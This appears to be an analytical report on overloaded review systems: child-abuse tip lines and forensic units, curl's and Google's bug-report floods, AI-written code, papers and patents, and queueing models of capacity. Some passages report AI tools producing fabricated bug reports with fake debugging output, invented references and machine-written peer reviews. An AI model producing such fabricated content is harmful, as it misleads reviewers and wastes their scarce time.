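US law treats wholly synthetic images differently from images of real children, and a ruling in August 2026 widened the difference. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government could not prosecute Anderegg for possessing the AI-generated images at home.

According to Judge Lee's opinion in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the case began in October 2023, when Meta told the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent a child what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Police traced the account to Anderegg and searched his home. The government charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16. It conceded that the images did not show an actual child.

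The court based its decision on older Supreme Court rulings. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed the government to ban possession of abuse images of actual children, even at home. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected essentially the same arguments for banning virtual images that the government later made against Anderegg. The appeals court said it had some concerns about where these cases draw the line, but had no power to change it.

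A concurring judge said courts would benefit from more Supreme Court guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also calls on the Court to clarify the law.

PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026) explains that the ruling covers only home possession of images that don't depict a particular child. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a child were not part of the appeal and still stand. The ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

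Hayes (2026), in *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reports that an advocate in neighbouring Missouri worries about the ruling's effect there. But Missouri is in the Eighth Circuit, where the appeals court upheld a man's conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025). The court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. In March 2026, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

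The differences between US and UK law look roughly like this.

| What the image shows | Possession at home, US | Production or distribution, US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a real child | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| A real, identifiable child in an AI-altered image | Generally a crime | Generally a crime | Crime |
| A realistic child who does not exist | Protected in the Seventh Circuit if obscene; unsettled nationally | Crime if obscene | Crime |
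| A cartoon or drawing of a fictional child | Disputed in the same way | Crime if obscene | Crime if it meets the legal test for a "prohibited image" |

The Seventh Circuit's decision is unlikely to save investigators much time. Suppose the Indiana task force seizes a computer that holds only synthetic images. If the owner kept them at home, there is no federal possession case. But staff can establish this only by examining the computer for images of real children and for signs that the owner made or shared the synthetic ones. The decision mostly affects which charges prosecutors can bring after that examination.

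A suspect with photographs of real abuse now has a stronger reason to claim that an AI system made them, which researchers call the "deepfake defence". The Internet Watch Foundation says such arguments are limited so far in cases involving abuse material. If they become common, prosecutors may have to identify the child or find other proof that a photograph is genuine, and some of that extra work would fall to forensic units with long queues.

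In the UK, prosecutors don't need to prove that the child exists. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers realistic "pseudo-photographs" as well as photographs, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of prohibited images that aren't realistic, including cartoons. British police may therefore have a crime to investigate even when they are sure an image is synthetic. They still need to know whether the child is real, because a real child may need protection. Photographs and realistic synthetic images also go through the same grading by severity, so a large AI-generated collection means more grading.

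Laws elsewhere are less consistent, which complicates investigations that cross borders. In February 2025 Europol supported police from 19 countries in an operation against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse material. The police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the work "exceptionally challenging".

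## Bug reports, code, papers and patents written by machines

Software projects usually find out whether a reported security flaw was real, because someone has to reproduce it before anyone can fix it, whereas police seldom learn whether a tip they closed was genuine. Some projects publish the results, which makes it much easier to see how a flood of machine-written submissions affects reviewers. The best record comes from curl, which received a flood of bad AI-assisted reports and then a flood of good ones.

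### How curl's reports got worse

curl is a free tool and code library for moving data across the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and servers. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and a team of seven checks the reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, works on curl full time, but some of the others may have only three hours a week for it.

In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of genuine flaws through HackerOne, a platform that passes security researchers' reports to the organisations affected. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg (2024) counted 477 reports over the first five and a half years, or about seven a month. The team confirmed 15.4 per cent as vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) and another 19.4 per cent as ordinary bugs. The remaining 65 per cent were neither, but the team could usually dismiss them in a few minutes.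 Stenberg was more worried about long, well-argued reports that were wrong, because they could take a long time to disprove.

AI systems made reports of this kind very easy to write. Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 only about 5 per cent of the year's submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. The team was reading about 20 reports for each real flaw, instead of six or seven. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so one report could take up to 12 person-hours.

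One bug report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol, and included a demonstration and output from a debugging session. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the session was fake and the function it named did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

It is less clear how much of the decline AI caused. Stenberg classed about 20 per cent of the 2025 submissions as "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. Without them, the confirmed share would have been about 6 per cent instead of 5. He suspected that AI had also helped with many of the bad reports that he couldn't identify as machine-written, but nobody could measure this.

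Bad reports kept arriving through the winter. In one week of December, the curl team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 20 December 2025. Good reports reached the team by other routes that week, so the HackerOne figure makes the situation look somewhat worse than it was. By early 2026, Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was genuine. The project ended its reward programme on 31 January in an attempt to reduce the number of bad reports (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

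### How they got better and the queue got longer

curl accepted reports through the code-sharing site GitHub in February, then went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. The reports that followed were quite different. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all of them involved AI, and that 15 to 16 per cent were genuine vulnerabilities. Many more of the rest described real bugs.

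| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | About 7 a month | 15.4 per cent |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5 per cent |
| Early 2026, Stenberg's estimate | No figure | 3 to 5 per cent |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15 to 16 per cent |
| One batch on 5 November 2026 | 45 at once | 11 per cent |

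Asked on social media what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of the rewards may also have helped, but other projects saw the same improvement. Developers from more than two dozen of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend in an informal poll by Stenberg. Better AI tools are therefore the more likely main cause.

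The better reports made the team's work harder. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that more than one report was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours. On one public holiday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, according to his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. Two years earlier, the team would have received that many in two months.

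A genuine report takes so much time because it requires work that rejecting a bad one doesn't. Once the flaw is confirmed, someone has to judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out which versions it affects and publish a warning for users. The team also discusses these steps with the person who reported it.

Suppose that rejecting a report takes four hours of the team's time and dealing with a genuine flaw takes 20. At the 2025 rate of confirmation, 20 reports contain one real flaw and take 96 hours. In 2026, 40 reports arrive in the same period, six of them genuine, and they take 256 hours. Arrivals (λ) have doubled, and the average time per report (τ) has risen by a third because a larger share of reports lead to a repair. The workload is about 2.7 times as large, although each report is three times as likely to be genuine.

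A filter that removed every invalid report would have cut the 2025 workload in this example from 96 hours to 20. In 2026 it would leave 120 hours, more than the unfiltered workload for 2025. A project set up to filter out invalid reports may therefore be badly prepared for a flood of accurate ones. The example also leaves out time spent fixing ordinary bugs, which made up about 43 per cent of curl's reports in 2026.

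### Small flaws that nobody can ignore

By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg. The reward programme took more than six years, from April 2019 to July 2025, to find the same number.

Most of these flaws matter little. AI systems try strange combinations of curl's many options, and Stenberg complains that they find problems almost no user would encounter. But the team can't simply ignore them. Vulnerabilities get an entry in CVE, an international catalogue that security teams rely on. If curl refuses an entry for a genuine flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else may create one.

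Even a correct refusal can lead to more work. In February 2026 a reporter disputed curl's decision not to list a bug that the team had fixed in December. MITRE, which handled the appeal, asked for curl's reasons that month and again in May and June. Stenberg gave much the same answer each time, and MITRE agreed with him on 24 June.

Most of the flaws were minor, but on 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a serious one that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was the first flaw the team had rated "high" since October 2023. Stenberg (2026) announced that the release, on 14 October, would also fix 21 other vulnerabilities. A team that had stopped reading reports carefully because most flaws were trivial might have missed this one.

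The researcher had found it with OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source software for flaws. curl joined the service and on 5 November received an email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team found that 41 were real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs. The last was so wrong that its suggested repair would have created the weakness it described. Stenberg added the bugs to curl's public tracker over several days to avoid overloading his colleagues. When he wrote about the batch, eleven still needed attention.

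Stenberg doesn't expect the pressure to ease soon. In October he wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. The project had already refused vulnerability reports throughout July, and since 26 October it has handled less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help. He concedes that this doesn't reduce the work each report needs.

### Google's pause

Google stopped accepting many reports about its own open-source software on 1 October 2026. Its reward programme, which began in August 2022, covers projects such as the programming language Go and pays $100 to $31,337 for a flaw. Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

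The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested, since it covers flaws in the products themselves but not supply-chain flaws, such as a way to tamper with the code before users receive it. Google is still working through reports it received before October. Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that researchers can still use Google's other reward programmes. The company has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

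Google's experience may be less different from curl's than it appears. About 85 per cent of curl's reports in the spring of 2026 were not vulnerabilities, so Stenberg, too, could have said that the vast majority were invalid. He called them high quality because so many described real bugs. Google has given no figures, and it is unclear how it classes a report of a genuine but harmless bug. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, recounts that Google complained in March about invented bugs as well as low-impact ones, so at least some of the reports it received were worthless.

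The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in the spring of 2026. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), AI had sped up reporting so much that projects could no longer assess and fix what they received.

Small projects are the least able to handle a surge of reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that popular projects used to receive two or three reports a week and less popular ones about one a month. Some projects now receive hundreds at once. If each report takes a volunteer two hours, the low end of Robinson's range, 200 reports would take ten weeks of full-time work.

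### Twice as much code to review

Companies have more control over what their reviewers receive, since the code comes from their own staff, but one mid-sized software company still overloaded its reviewers. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer that were merged, or made part of the product.

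He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. By April 2026 it had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The evidence that AI caused much of the increase is strong, because the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. They are less sure of the exact size of the effect, because developers chose when to start.

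Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the rate of repairs after merging.

The flat share of reverted changes is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the quality of the company's code. If reviewers had been approving many changes that broke the product, developers would have had to undo or repair a larger share. But the total number of changes doubled, so the number of reverted changes doubled too, and somebody has to deal with each one.

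The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence of how carefully people reviewed the code. The share of changes that go in with an error depends on how many contain one before review and how many of those errors review catches. Suppose 10 per cent of changes contain an error and review catches 60 per cent of those errors. Then 4 per cent of all changes go in with an error. If AI tools reduce the initial share to 6 per cent but review catches only a third of the errors, the result is again 4 per cent. The revert rate would not show that review had become much worse.

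The automated reviewers may also have caught what people no longer looked for, or human review may never have caught much. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, which would have different consequences for a company that wanted to cut human review further.

Reverts also measure only the errors that someone noticed. A security flaw can go undetected for years, and most of the AI-authored changes were only a few months old when the study ended. The company gave its staff unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound, not an industry average.

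Open-source AI projects show a similar drop in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as the projects' output grew, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Comments are a rough measure of attention, because AI systems can produce many routine lines that need no discussion. To test understanding more directly, the paper proposes that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help.

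### Papers that are wrong and papers that don't matter

Scientific journals also receive unwanted submissions, which Bichler and Gopal divide into flawed papers, whose results are fabricated or mistaken, and marginal ones, which are valid but add little. A check for errors can stop the flawed papers, but the marginal ones pass it and go on to the referees, much as a report of a real but trivial bug still reaches human reviewers at curl.

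One experiment suggests that AI systems can already produce large numbers of marginal papers. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents produced 936 studies with code and data. In blinded comparisons, these scored higher than recent human preprints for experimental rigour but lower for novelty and significance. Referees who had only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions, so they could barely tell the two apart.

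In Bichler and Gopal's model, a filter for significance becomes more useful relative to a filter for errors as the ratio of marginal to flawed papers rises. If a journal receives 300 flawed papers and 100 marginal ones, the error filter is more useful. If it receives 100 flawed papers and 300 marginal ones, even an excellent error filter would leave most of the unwanted papers in the queue. The balance also depends on how each filter affects what authors submit and what referees wrongly accept.

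The number of papers AI has added is harder to establish. Naito reports that in 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a large online archive for papers not yet peer reviewed, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. The section had seen a surge of submissions and attributed it largely to AI-assisted writing. Its staff handle these papers every day, so their judgment deserves some weight, but it is not a measurement of how much AI contributed to the surge.

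Better evidence comes from a study of more than two million preprints, also cited by Naito. Authors who adopted AI language models increased their output by 24 to 89 per cent, depending on their field and background. Some may have turned to AI because they already had more to write, so the models may not have caused the whole increase. A higher count also doesn't mean the extra papers are bad.

Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42 per cent after the release of ChatGPT, according to Bichler and Gopal. This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, particularly since scientific output was already growing faster than the number of researchers. The cause makes little difference to the workload, though. If a journal already used 80 per cent of its referees' time and every paper still needed the same attention, 42 per cent more papers would require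 114 per cent of the time available.

### When the reviewer is a machine too

Referees can also use AI to write their reviews. An estimated 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, were fully AI-generated, according to Naito.

Estimates like this normally rely on detection software, which can mistake human writing for machine writing. But even if the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human-written reviews and caught every AI-written one, the true share would still be about 17 per cent.

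The estimate does not show why referees used AI systems for their reviews. Some may have had too many papers, and others may have wanted to avoid the work even with a light load. Some may also have read the paper carefully and asked an AI system to turn their rough notes into a review. Whatever the reasons, even when every paper has its full set of reviews, the conference cannot reliably tell how many of them involved a person reading the paper.

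Some referees seem to miss problems that a simple check would find. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS (another machine learning conference) and USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, but the referees of these papers either didn't check the references or didn't act on what they found. Referees may have been just as careless before AI, when there were fewer invented references to miss.

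### Japan's December surge

The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. According to Naito, the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

That link is the weakest of those described here. A monthly total doesn't show who filed the applications or how they wrote them. A few companies filing in bulk or a rush to beat a deadline could produce the same jump. AI may well have made such bulk filing practical, but showing this would require a breakdown by applicant and evidence of how applicants drafted their texts.

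Whatever caused the increase, it could create a great deal of work. December's total exceeded November's by about 52,000 applications. If each extra application took 23.4 hours, the time allotted to a senior US examiner of AI patents, examining them all would take about 1.2 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 700 examiners. The Japanese office doesn't face all of this at once, because it examines an application only if someone requests it within three years of filing. Some applicants will never request examination, but the rest could keep examiners busy long after the number of new filings has returned to normal.

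## Estimating the load at which review degrades

A review unit can answer too late, leave items unexamined, read them too fast to be accurate, or slow down because its queue is too long. Each failure has its own degradation threshold, the load beyond which delay, coverage or accuracy becomes unacceptable by a stated standard. Few agencies publish enough data to locate their thresholds, so estimates for tip lines and forensic units have to combine published counts with assumed review times. These estimates are only illustrative.

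### Four thresholds

| What goes wrong | When it starts | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delay passes a set limit | Often well below ρ = 1 | Age of every item, open or closed |
| Some items get no proper review | ρ = 1 | Reviewer hours needed and available |
| Reviewers spend too little time per item to be accurate | When actual time falls below τ, sometimes before ρ reaches 1 | Errors found by re-examining closed items |
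| The queue slows the reviewers down | When the backlog passes a tipping point | Closures per reviewer-hour at different backlogs |

A well-chosen delay limit reflects how waiting affects a case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unique Resource and Enforcement Issues* (2023), police who wait too long may be unable to get a search warrant because the lead has gone stale, or may get one only for a court to suppress the evidence.

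The utilisation at which a unit exceeds its time limit depends on its size. In the single-reviewer model, 95 per cent of items finish within three times the average time. To finish 95 per cent of items within a day, a unit that can close 100 items a day can therefore run at 97 per cent of capacity, but one that can close ten has to stay below 70 per cent.

The average turnaround for finished cases can fall while the backlog grows. Montana's state forensic unit completed 32 cases in 2022 in an average of 135 days, and 35 cases in 2023 in an average of 70 days, according to the Montana Department of Justice's *Computer and Internet Crime Unit* (2024). Over the same year, its pending cases rose from 42 to 61, which is 21 months of work at 35 completions a year. The queue for an examiner is shorter than 61 cases because some are waiting for software to guess a passcode, which can take up to 23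 years. Even so, the drop in average turnaround is a poor guide to how long a newly seized phone will wait.

The coverage threshold is a ρ of 1, above which a unit can't review everything. Montana comes closer than most states to publishing the counts needed to check this. The Montana Department of Justice's *Updated Legislative Report on Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force* (2024) accounts for all 2,429 tips received in the 2024 fiscal year. The state closed 678, passed 520 to other agencies and gave 108 to its own two agents. The remaining 1,123, or 46 per cent, still needed legal steps or a decision. A year earlier the remainder was 148 out of 1,713, or 9 per cent, according to the department's *Legislative Report on Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force FY 23* (2023).

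Some of those 1,123 tips were probably waiting for a judge or an internet provider rather than a reviewer, but the department also says it can't investigate every tip. Its next update, from December 2024, covers only tips that arrived in the new fiscal year, so it doesn't show what happened to the earlier 1,123.

Accuracy can fail while the hours still seem to add up. Managers who calculate λτ/C from the time reviewers actually spend will find spare capacity in any unit where people are rushing. τ has to be the time an accurate review needs, which depends on how many errors the unit is willing to accept. Bartolucci and Vivo write the chance that an error survives r hours of checking as

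p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of an error before checking, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of checking removes, and κ is again the effectiveness of review. Suppose p₀ is 20 per cent, p∞ is 1 per cent and κ is 3. Reducing the risk to 5 per cent takes 31 minutes per item, and reducing it to 3 per cent takes 45. A tip desk with 160 hours a week for review could handle about 310 tips at 5 per cent risk or 210 at 3 per cent.

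To find the threshold, Naito suggests plotting error rates against daily workload for each type of task, keeping the workload below the point where errors start to rise, and occasionally planting known errors as a check. Measuring error rates takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If a supervisor re-examines 300 closed tips and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At half an hour per tip, the re-examination would take nearly a week of the tip desk's time.

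The backlog beyond which a unit's queue keeps growing depends on the arrival rate. In the earlier example of a unit that slows as its queue grows, that backlog was 150 at 90 arrivals a day. On the same assumptions, it is 225 at 85 arrivals a day and 75 at 95, so a much smaller surge can push a busier unit past it. Managers looking for this slowdown in their own records should compare cases of the same type, because a run of difficult cases lengthens the queue and reduces closures even if the queue itself slows nobody down.

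### How much depends on minutes per item

Amazon's 1.1 million unusable reports show how sensitive these estimates are to τ. A working year here is 1,800 hours.

| Assumed time per report | Reviewer hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| None, because software sets them aside | 0 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 3,100 | 1.7 |
| 1 minute | 18,300 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 91,700 | 51 |
| 30 minutes | 550,000 | 306 |

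The imaginary detective in Lawfare loses half an hour on one duplicate tip. That is far too long an estimate for a stream of reports from one company that have no file attached, because staff would soon learn to recognise them. If people opened these reports at all, one minute each is a reasonable guess.

Procedure affects τ too. Montana combines each week's tips into one search warrant application. The state received 3,542 tips between June 2025 and May 2026, or about 68 a week, according to the Northern Plains Independent. If the weekly application takes six hours, the warrant adds about five minutes to each tip, whereas a separate application might add two hours.

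### Why investigations per tip is not coverage

Indiana's 3,164 investigations in 2025 equalled 10.7 per cent of its 29,635 tips. Tips had risen by 38 per cent in a year, according to the Indianapolis radio station WIBC (2026). If they rose by another 38 per cent and the number of investigations stayed the same, investigations would equal 7.7 per cent of tips.

Indiana may review more than a tenth of its tips, because a detective can examine a tip properly and close it without opening an investigation. Several tips may also involve the same suspect, and some investigations don't start with a tip. Louisville television station WDRB reports that one Indiana operation drew on complaints from citizens as well as CyberTipline reports.

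The ratio of investigations to tips can be misleading. The California State Assembly's *National ICAC Program Background* reports that in 2024 the San Jose task force received 13,451 tips and counted 14,442 investigations, a ratio of 107 per cent. The ratio can exceed 100 per cent because the count includes investigations that officers began themselves. It was 84 per cent in Sacramento and 19 per cent in Los Angeles. VermontBiz's *AG Clark marks National Child Abuse Prevention Month* reports 293 completed investigations and 1,082 tips in Vermont, or 27 per cent. Much of this variation probably comes from what each task force calls an investigation.

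Changes within one task force are more informative. In Los Angeles the ratio of investigations to tips fell from 31 per cent in 2022 to 19 per cent in 2024. Tips rose by only 3 per cent while investigations fell by more than a third, so a flood of tips can't be the main explanation. The task force may have lost staff, taken on longer cases or changed how it counts.

The ratio is still useful for estimating staffing needs. To keep it at 10.7 per cent after another 38 per cent rise in tips, Indiana would need to do about 1,200 more investigations a year. That is work for 13 full-time investigators if each investigation takes 20 hours, seven if it takes 10, and 27 if it takes 40. The calculation assumes that the new tips are as good as the old ones, which is doubtful if the extra volume comes from a badly tuned detector.

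Indiana's utilisation is much harder to estimate, because the size of a task force is a poor guide to C. If triaging a tip takes ten minutes and investigating a case takes 20 hours, as assumed earlier, the 2025 workload comes to about 68,000 hours, or two and a half hours a week for each of the task force's 520 officers. They would have a lot of spare capacity if they all worked on nothing else, but many probably fit these cases around other police work, and the state doesn't publish how many hours they have for them.

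### When a backlog stays level for years

The number of devices waiting for examination in England and Wales has stayed close to 20,000 since 2019, apart from the inspectors' higher count in 2022, according to ITV News' *Reporting the case is my biggest regret* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that forensic units are roughly keeping up.

But an overloaded unit's backlog can also level off because some items leave without a review. If police send 50,000 devices a year, examiners finish 40,000, and officers withdraw the other 10,000 because the case has collapsed or the suspect has pleaded guilty, the backlog doesn't change even though ρ is 1.25.

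Officers may also adjust to the delay. A detective who expects to wait 18 months may send one phone instead of three, or settle for a quick check on a police station kiosk. The phones detectives hold back never appear in λ, so the backlog can stay level even when the unit has too few examiners. If the unit then hires more, detectives may start sending those phones, and the backlog may still stay level even though the unit is examining more devices.

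The size of the queue is also hard to convert into hours of work. Examining 20,000 devices would take 56 working years at five hours per device, 222 at 20 hours and 444 at 40 hours. Anyone estimating the time it will take to clear the backlog needs to know the mix of devices at least as much as the number.

### When growing load overtakes capacity

So far, λ, τ and C have been fixed. In an August 2026 paper, Naito considers what happens if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount. The workload is λτ, so an increase in either factor raises it. If a unit gets 20 per cent more items and each takes 8 per cent longer, its load grows by about 30 per cent.

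Let ρ₀ be today's utilisation, g the annual growth of load, and a the staff added each year as a share of today's staff. After t years, utilisation is

ρ(t) = ρ₀(1 + g)^t / (1 + at)

Load overtakes capacity when this reaches 1. Taking logarithms gives

t ln(1 + g) = ln(1/ρ₀) + ln(1 + at)

The left side starts at zero and rises in a straight line. The right side starts above zero, because ρ₀ is below 1, but rises more and more slowly, so the line eventually crosses the curve exactly once. A unit therefore runs out of capacity in finite time, however much spare capacity it starts with and however steadily it hires.

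For a unit that is half full today, the formula gives the following results.

| Growth of load | Growth of capacity | Years until load overtakes capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent a year | None | 2.6 |
| 30 per cent a year | 10 per cent of today's staff added each year | 3.9 |
| 30 per cent a year | 20 per cent of today's staff added each year | 5.5 |
| 30 per cent a year | Doubled at once, then none | 5.3 |
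| 30 per cent a year, after a permanent 95 per cent cut | None | 14.1 |
| 15 per cent a year | None | 5.0 |
| 30 per cent a year | 20 per cent a year, compounding | 8.7 |
| 30 per cent a year | 30 per cent a year, compounding | Never |

If load grows by 30 per cent a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, so doubling capacity is enough for 2.6 years. Keeping up for another 2.6 years would require four times today's staff. After a permanent 95 per cent cut, the load takes 11.4 years to return to its original level. It returns sooner if the cut fades, for example because senders find a way around a filter.

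Reducing the growth rate, by contrast, lengthens all of the time remaining before load exceeds capacity. Halving the rate from 30 to 15 per cent nearly doubles that time, which is why Naito favours limits on what enters review. If capacity also compounds, load overtakes it only if load grows faster, which explains the last two rows of the table.

Naito also ran a simulation in which submissions grew by 10 to 27 per cent a year and time per item by 10 to 40 per cent. When the simulated institutions only added supervision, half of them had run out of capacity by year five. Naito calls the range for submissions plausible but not established, and has no direct evidence for the range for time per item. The five-year result therefore depends on these assumptions and is not a forecast for any real office.

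### Will the growth last?

Tips did grow at a compound rate for a while. The number referred to US task forces rose about 35 per cent a year, from 76,603 in fiscal year 2016 to 342,140 in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Montana's rose 49 per cent a year, from 798 in 2021 to 2,640 in 2024, according to the Montana Department of Justice. Growth there has since slowed to about 23 per cent.

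Elsewhere, the number of reports has stopped growing. California's five task forces together received about 73,000 tips in 2022, 84,600 in 2023 and 84,800 in 2024. The CyberTipline's total fell from more than 32 million reports in 2022 to 21.3 million in 2025, although at least some of that fall comes from bundling duplicate reports.

Tips also tend to jump when a large company changes what it reports. Amazon and all its subsidiaries sent 64,195 reports in 2024, according to The Star, and its AI division alone sent 1.1 million in 2025. Extending that trend would have led to a forecast of about 19 million for 2026. Steady compound growth also poorly describes tips in Indiana, which averaged about 2,000 a month through August 2025 and nearly 3,400 a month for the rest of the year.

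This weakens Naito's result as a long-range prediction for tip lines, but a unit that is nearly full can still be overloaded soon. At 90 per cent utilisation, load exceeds fixed capacity in five months if it grows 30 per cent a year, and within a year if it grows 12 per cent.

The evidence on capacity mostly supports Naito. Rinehart and O'Brien-Powers (2024), in *Child Online Safety Enforcement at Scale*, report that task force funding rose 34 per cent while referred tips rose nearly fourfold. Indiana's task force grew by 11 per cent in about 13 months. Over a few years, linear and compound growth in staff give similar results. In the half-full unit, adding 10 per cent of the original staff each year delays the crossing to 3.9 years, and 10 per cent compound growth delays it to 4.1.

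### Can AI make capacity compound too?

Naito treats AI assistance for reviewers as a one-off boost, like doubling the staff. This may be too pessimistic, since AI tools keep improving and the time a person spends on each item could keep falling. To match 30 per cent growth, that time would have to fall by 23 per cent every year. A half-hour review would have to take eight minutes after five years and about two after ten.

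AI assistance can increase a unit's capacity only so far if a person still has to look at every item. Suppose it cuts the human time per item, including rework, from 30 minutes to 24 in a unit with 50 reviewer hours a day. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for an overloaded team, the unit has to send at least 83 per cent of items through the AI route to keep up with 120 arrivals a day. At 130 arrivals, it falls behind even if it sends all of them.

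Capacity could grow much faster if software settled some items by itself. Naito objects that a person accountable for the result would still have to verify the software's work. But if auditing a random sample is enough, the work of verifying would barely grow with the number of items, because the sample needed to check a given error rate stays about the same size.

But in child protection, the number of missed cases matters as well as the rate. Suppose an agency will accept at most 100 wrongly closed tips a year. If software closes 10,000 tips, the error rate can be no more than 1 per cent, and an audit of 300 closures that finds no errors is reasonable evidence that the software meets that limit. If software closes 100,000, the rate can be no more than 0.1 per cent, and the audit has to cover 3,000. The human work therefore grows in proportion to the volume, though more slowly if auditors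 can concentrate on the riskiest closures.

Capacity for mechanical checks such as hash matching can grow as fast as computing power. Naito accepts that the argument that human reviewers become overloaded would weaken if such checks could settle a growing share of submissions.

### The data a real estimate needs

An agency that wanted to replace these illustrations with real estimates would need to publish:

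- items received each month, by sender and type, with duplicates counted separately and each category defined;
- the spread of review times for each type of item, including time spent on warrants and rework;
- reviewer hours actually available, after court, training and leave;
- the age of every open item, including devices that officers have seized but not submitted;
- how each item left the queue, whether by full review, quick closure, merger with another case, withdrawal or expiry;
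- error rates from regular re-examination of closed items.

Many agencies could produce the counts from their case management systems. Review times and error rates are harder to obtain, because staff would have to log their hours and recheck finished work. Asking staff whether they are shorthanded is a weak substitute, because the answers can't be converted into hours. In a 2024 University of New Hampshire survey of 500 US investigators and forensic examiners, for example, 38.3 per cent reported too few investigators and 33 per cent too few forensic examiners.

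US law once required some of this information. The U.S. Code's *Establishment of National Strategy for Child Exploitation Prevention and Interdiction* required the Attorney General to review the forensic backlog at each FBI regional laboratory, estimate the backlog at state and local ones, and plan how to reduce them. The Justice Department was supposed to issue the strategy every two years, but when GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed its compliance, it had issued only two, in 2010 and 2016.

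Congress rewrote the requirements on 18 December 2025. According to the amended text on PolicyRisk's *Establishment of National Strategy for Child Exploitation Prevention and Interdiction* page, the strategy is now due every four years and must estimate the resources each task force needs to respond to these crimes at scale. A credible estimate would require review times and available hours, so it could be more useful than a count of waiting devices, but the law no longer requires the strategy to report the forensic backlog.

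## Which cases to take first

An overloaded unit can't examine everything, but its managers can choose the order. A better order doesn't give reviewers more time, so it shortens the wait for some items only by lengthening it for others. When items arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, the order also determines which items are never opened.

### From first come, first served to the cμ rule

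Taking cases first come, first served requires no triage time, and senders gain nothing by exaggerating. If staff can't tell the cases apart in advance, no other order gives a shorter average wait. But a chat in which someone is blackmailing a child has to wait behind every meme that arrived before it.

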